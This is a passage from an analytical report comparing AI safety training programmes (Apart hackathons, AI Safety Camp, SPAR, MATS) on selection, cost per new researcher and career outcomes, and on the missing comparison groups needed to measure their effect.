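| Time | Up to about 48 hours in all | 10 hours a week | 5–20 hours a week | Full-time |
| Selection | None for online entry | Project leads choose their teams | Mentors choose their mentees | Several stages, then mentors choose |
| Guidance | Mentors answer questions | A project lead with some research experience | A mentor for 2–10 hours a week | A mentor and a research manager |
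| Output | Short report | Paper, tool, report or campaign | Usually a paper, and a talk or poster | Research papers and posts |
| Recent size | 971 sign-ups, 234 entries (September 2026) | 27 public projects (early 2026); 159 participants (2024) | 500+ mentees expected from 6,000 applications (latest 2026 round) | About 120 offers (summer 2026) |

Over 13 weeks, an AI Safety Camp participant works about 130 hours and a SPAR mentee between 65 and 260. Both programmes give people much longer than a hackathon does to learn from someone more experienced, but they also turn applicants away. Kairos, which runs SPAR, received 6,000 applications for one round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. If each of the 6,000 came from a different person, SPAR accepted roughly one in twelve. SPAR has grown quickly from the 309 mentees Kairos reported in autumn 2025. AI Safety Camp is smaller, and only two staff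 ran the 2024 edition for its 159 participants, according to its *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*.

MATS advises prospective applicants to gain experience in programmes such as SPAR first. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 (5 per cent) received offers, according to an unsigned working analysis of selection at MATS.

Career records suggest a similar order. Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, and doesn't cover hackathons. Thirteen people had moved directly between SPAR and MATS, nine between AI Safety Camp and MATS, and five between SPAR and the Apart Fellowship. Of the 52 Apart fellows, six had done another fellowship before Apart and nine did one afterwards. Of the 218 MATS fellows, by contrast, 33 had done another fellowship before and 15 did one afterwards. Apart and MATS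 aren't among the ten most common pairs, so Clay found at most four direct moves between them. The true number may be higher, because people often leave less prestigious programmes off LinkedIn.

### Arb's assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp has the fullest public study of what participants did next. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp. For *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Holton and Yagudin (2024) looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and had taken place long enough ago to see participants' later careers.

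They first found 21 people who had published nothing before the camp and had since published something on AI or AI safety, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. They then removed those who already had research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people, or 7.9 per cent, who had plausibly changed career because of the camp.

A survey of participants from every camp drew replies from 24 of the 249 people who had taken part. Four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, it led 1.6 per cent of all participants to start alignment research.

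Holton estimated, with 70 per cent confidence, that the camp turns 5 to 10 per cent of its participants into new researchers. The camp had proposed a budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year for about 100 participants. The cost per new researcher would therefore be between $6,000 and $60,000, with middle estimates of $12,000 (lower budget, lower rate) and $30,000 (higher budget, higher rate).

With only 101 people in the sample, sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 4 to 15 per cent. A larger sample still wouldn't show whether someone with no research experience was already on the way into AI safety, and Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that the camp draws people already interested in it. The method could also miss people the camp did bring into the field, such as an experienced machine-learning researcher who switched to safety, or someone who took a policy job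 and never published. It doesn't measure how good anyone's research was.

Arb wasn't disinterested either. Its directors, Misha Yagudin and Gavin Leech, had both attended the camp and had friends in its community. Holton investigated independently, but the directors and the camp's organisers could comment on the assessment before publication. The assessment gives Leech as a typical example of a researcher the camp produced. It also puts the number of survey respondents who called the camp pivotal at four in one place and five in another.

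Even so, Arb published the 1.6 per cent figure alongside the more flattering ones, and Holton had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed. Apart has published nothing similar. The placements it reports are more like the list of jobs in AI Safety Camp's appeals, and have the same weaknesses. AI Safety Camp's list includes two founders and four employees of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. MATS also counts Apollo among its successes, and quotes Apollo's chief executive as saying that the organisation would almost certainly not have happened without MATS.

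Apart and AI Safety Camp disagree about which jobs count as successes. Apart lists its placements at Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its achievements, while AI Safety Camp considers jobs at OpenAI harmful on balance and has serious concerns about those at other leading AI companies.

### Kairos's count and MATS's alumni

In 2026, Kairos identified around 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after joining one of its programmes. It had an AI agent search for past participants, then checked each match by hand and kept only people at organisations it considered committed to AI safety. This method is more systematic than Apart's, which relied largely on hearing from people, and the definition is stricter than one that includes contractors.

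The 80 people come from all of Kairos's programmes, including its support for university groups and its short workshops. Kairos doesn't say how many came through SPAR or how many people it searched for, so SPAR's success rate can't be calculated from the count. Kairos believes it was the main influence on a very large fraction of the 80. It cites surveys from before and after its programmes, and the many people who had been in no other AI safety programme. Their not having attended another programme makes double counting less likely, but people can enter the field without attending any programme. Kairos called the exercise a "shallow retrospective" and published it while announcing $50 million in new funding.

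MATS reports much higher rates. In 2024, it surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 78 per cent were doing alignment research, 49 per cent in a job or internship and 29 per cent independently. Even if none of the alumni who didn't reply were doing alignment research, that would be 36 per cent of all alumni of those programmes. By 2026, MATS reported that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 graduates were working in AI safety or security.

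These figures are poor benchmarks for an open hackathon, because MATS selects people who are already likely to succeed. In the 2024 survey, 30 per cent of respondents said they would have attended without a stipend. People with that much commitment might well have entered AI safety by another route.

### What a hackathon would have to achieve

Neither Apart nor Arb has compared the cost of the two programmes, so the following calculation is only an illustration. It estimates how many new researchers Apart would need to produce to match Arb's middle estimates for AI Safety Camp.

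At $12,500 for 300 people, a hackathon would match the camp if it produced one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. That means between about one researcher per hackathon and one every two or three hackathons, or 0.14 to 0.35 per cent of participants, compared with Arb's 5 to 10 per cent for the camp. For the 5,000 participants Apart had counted by November 2025, this would be 7 to 17 people. Apart had recorded 30 placements by then, so the hackathons would match the camp if between about a quarter and just over half of those placements were new researchers whom the hackathons themselves had brought into the field.

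The result looks much worse when Apart's whole budget is counted. Apart raised roughly $680,000 in the year to mid-2025. To achieve the same cost per researcher, it would have needed to produce 23 to 57 new researchers that year, whereas its 30 placements had taken three years.

| | Cost | New researchers needed to match the camp |
|---|---|---|
| One additional hackathon | $12,500 | 0.4–1.0 |
| Apart's whole budget for a year | about $680,000 | 23–57 |

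The two answers differ because the first counts only the cost of one more hackathon, while the second counts Apart's whole budget. The first leaves out most of the staff and systems that make a hackathon possible. The second is fairer to compare with Arb's figure, since Arb divided the camp's whole budget by its converts, but it attributes all of Apart's spending to a single result. Much of that money pays for the fellowship, which produces papers and may have helped people who were entering the field anyway. The calculation leaves out both benefits. Arb's cost estimate also leaves out the papers that AI Safety Camp produces.

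The local hub in Bogotá cost about $104 per attendee on top of the ordinary cost of a hackathon place, which would raise the conversion rate needed to between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent. Arb's range is also uncertain. At its highest estimate of $60,000 per new researcher, one hackathon would need to convert 0.07 per cent of participants, and Apart as a whole would need to produce 11 new researchers a year. At its lowest estimate of $6,000, those figures would rise to 0.7 per cent and 113.

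The programmes also serve people at different stages. Someone who discovers AI safety at a hackathon may then need SPAR, MATS or a year of funded study before anyone will hire them, and the hackathon's low cost doesn't cover any of that. Holton and Yagudin make the same point about the camp, describing programmes at different stages as complements. A cheap first step is valuable only if enough people can take the next one, and SPAR now rejects most applicants.

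### The missing comparison group

All these estimates depend on someone's judgement of what participants would have done otherwise. By autumn 2026, none of 17 training programmes in AI safety, including Apart, AI Safety Camp, SPAR and MATS, had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part. Only two reported the response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims.

Selective programmes could make such a comparison from records they already have. Many score their applicants, and the people just above the cut are probably much like those just below it. Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, points out that even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with job performance, so luck plays a large part near the cut. A programme could take both groups from an old round and look up how many people in each were working full-time in AI safety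 18 months later. If 60 per cent of those it narrowly accepted were, compared with 45 per cent of those it narrowly rejected, the programme's effect on people near the cut would be about 15 percentage points, much smaller than its 60 per cent success rate for them.

To reliably detect a gap of 15 points, this near-miss comparison would need about 170 people on each side of the cutoff, more than MATS admits in a round. Programmes would probably have to pool several rounds or combine their data. They would also need permission, or another legal basis, to use old applications for research.

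Ryan Kidd of MATS is reluctant to run an experiment that admits applicants at random, partly because MATS mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows. He also says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety as fast as possible, so it picks the strongest applicants it can, and that it need not be their only way in. The most important results can also take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to an experiment, but a study of past applicants wouldn't change whom MATS admits. It could also measure speed directly by comparing how long each group took to find a first job in the field.

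Kidd also says that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has investigated MATS's impact in detail. The funder hasn't published the results.

Another objection is that a programme can be useful without changing anyone's career, because employers may hire the same people but spend less time finding them. This could matter for Apart, whose hackathon with METR let a potential employer watch candidates work. A near-miss comparison would not measure that benefit, though researchers could ask employers about it directly.

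The comparison would also miss any effect on the best participants, who are never close to the cut. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training camps, expects that the top three people in a group of 15 will often have more impact than the other 12 combined. If so, the total effect could be large even if the average effect near the cut is small. But the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help, and nobody has the data to show how much taking part helped them.

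Apart has a more basic difficulty, because an open hackathon has no rejected applicants to compare with participants. The first selection point it could use is entry to the Studio, and the next is entry to the fellowship. Apart has the judges' scores, and the noise in them would help, because it makes it partly a matter of luck whether a team near the cutoff gets in. But at Apart's usual selection rate, a hackathon with 234 entries would send only 12 to 47 teams to the Studio, and teammates' careers are often linked, so Apart would need to combine data from many events. The comparison would show what the Studio or the fellowship adds to a hackathon, but not the effect of the hackathon itself.

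Hubs with limited space come closer to providing a comparison group. In Bogotá, Gelves accepted about 60 of 179 applicants. Following up the others would measure only the benefit of attending in person, since they could still have entered online.

### Which people the field lacks

Even a perfect estimate of how many people a hackathon brings into AI safety wouldn't show how much each of them adds to the field. If a newcomer takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled, the field hasn't gained a researcher. Holton and Yagudin made this point in 2024, writing that producing more researchers would not help if money were the real constraint.

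Junior researchers seem to be in good supply. In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation estimated that more than 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programmes for other kinds of work would train around 300. They reported that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, but that vacancies for generalists, who run programmes, manage staff and start organisations, often attract five or fewer qualified applicants despite hundreds of applications.

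Kairos and Constellation had an interest in this conclusion, because they were announcing a new residency for generalists in the same post. They also said only that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more. But others have reached similar conclusions. Żurek's review found shortages of experienced operations staff and of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and concluded that the lack of supervisors was making organisations extremely selective about junior hires. Even AI Safety Camp, which has an interest in arguing for more newcomers, told donors that the bottleneck had moved to salaries and management.

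There is still a case for bringing in newcomers. Kairos now thinks its most promising early-career participants begin to have an impact within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once expected, and it is expanding its support for them. It also considers short in-person workshops among the most effective ways to get people who already know about AI safety to start working on it full-time. This partly supports the idea that a few days can change a career, though Kairos selects about 30 people for each workshop and is assessing its own programme.

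A shortage of senior people strengthens the argument for Apart to concentrate on mid-career professionals. According to *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, several people consulted in 2026 thought that a competent senior professional could learn within weeks enough about AI safety for most generalist roles, while the judgement and contacts that senior roles require take years to build. A hackathon could give such a person a quick introduction, but participants write a research report, which is a poor test of whether they can manage a team. Participants in Apart's longer programmes also have a median of 4.3 years' experience, which is well short of senior.

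Generalists may benefit more from organising the hackathons. To run the Bogotá hub, Gelves had to find a venue, recruit judges, select participants and manage a budget. Employers say they struggle to find people who can do this kind of work. Every hub needs an organiser, but Apart's published totals don't cover what organisers went on to do.
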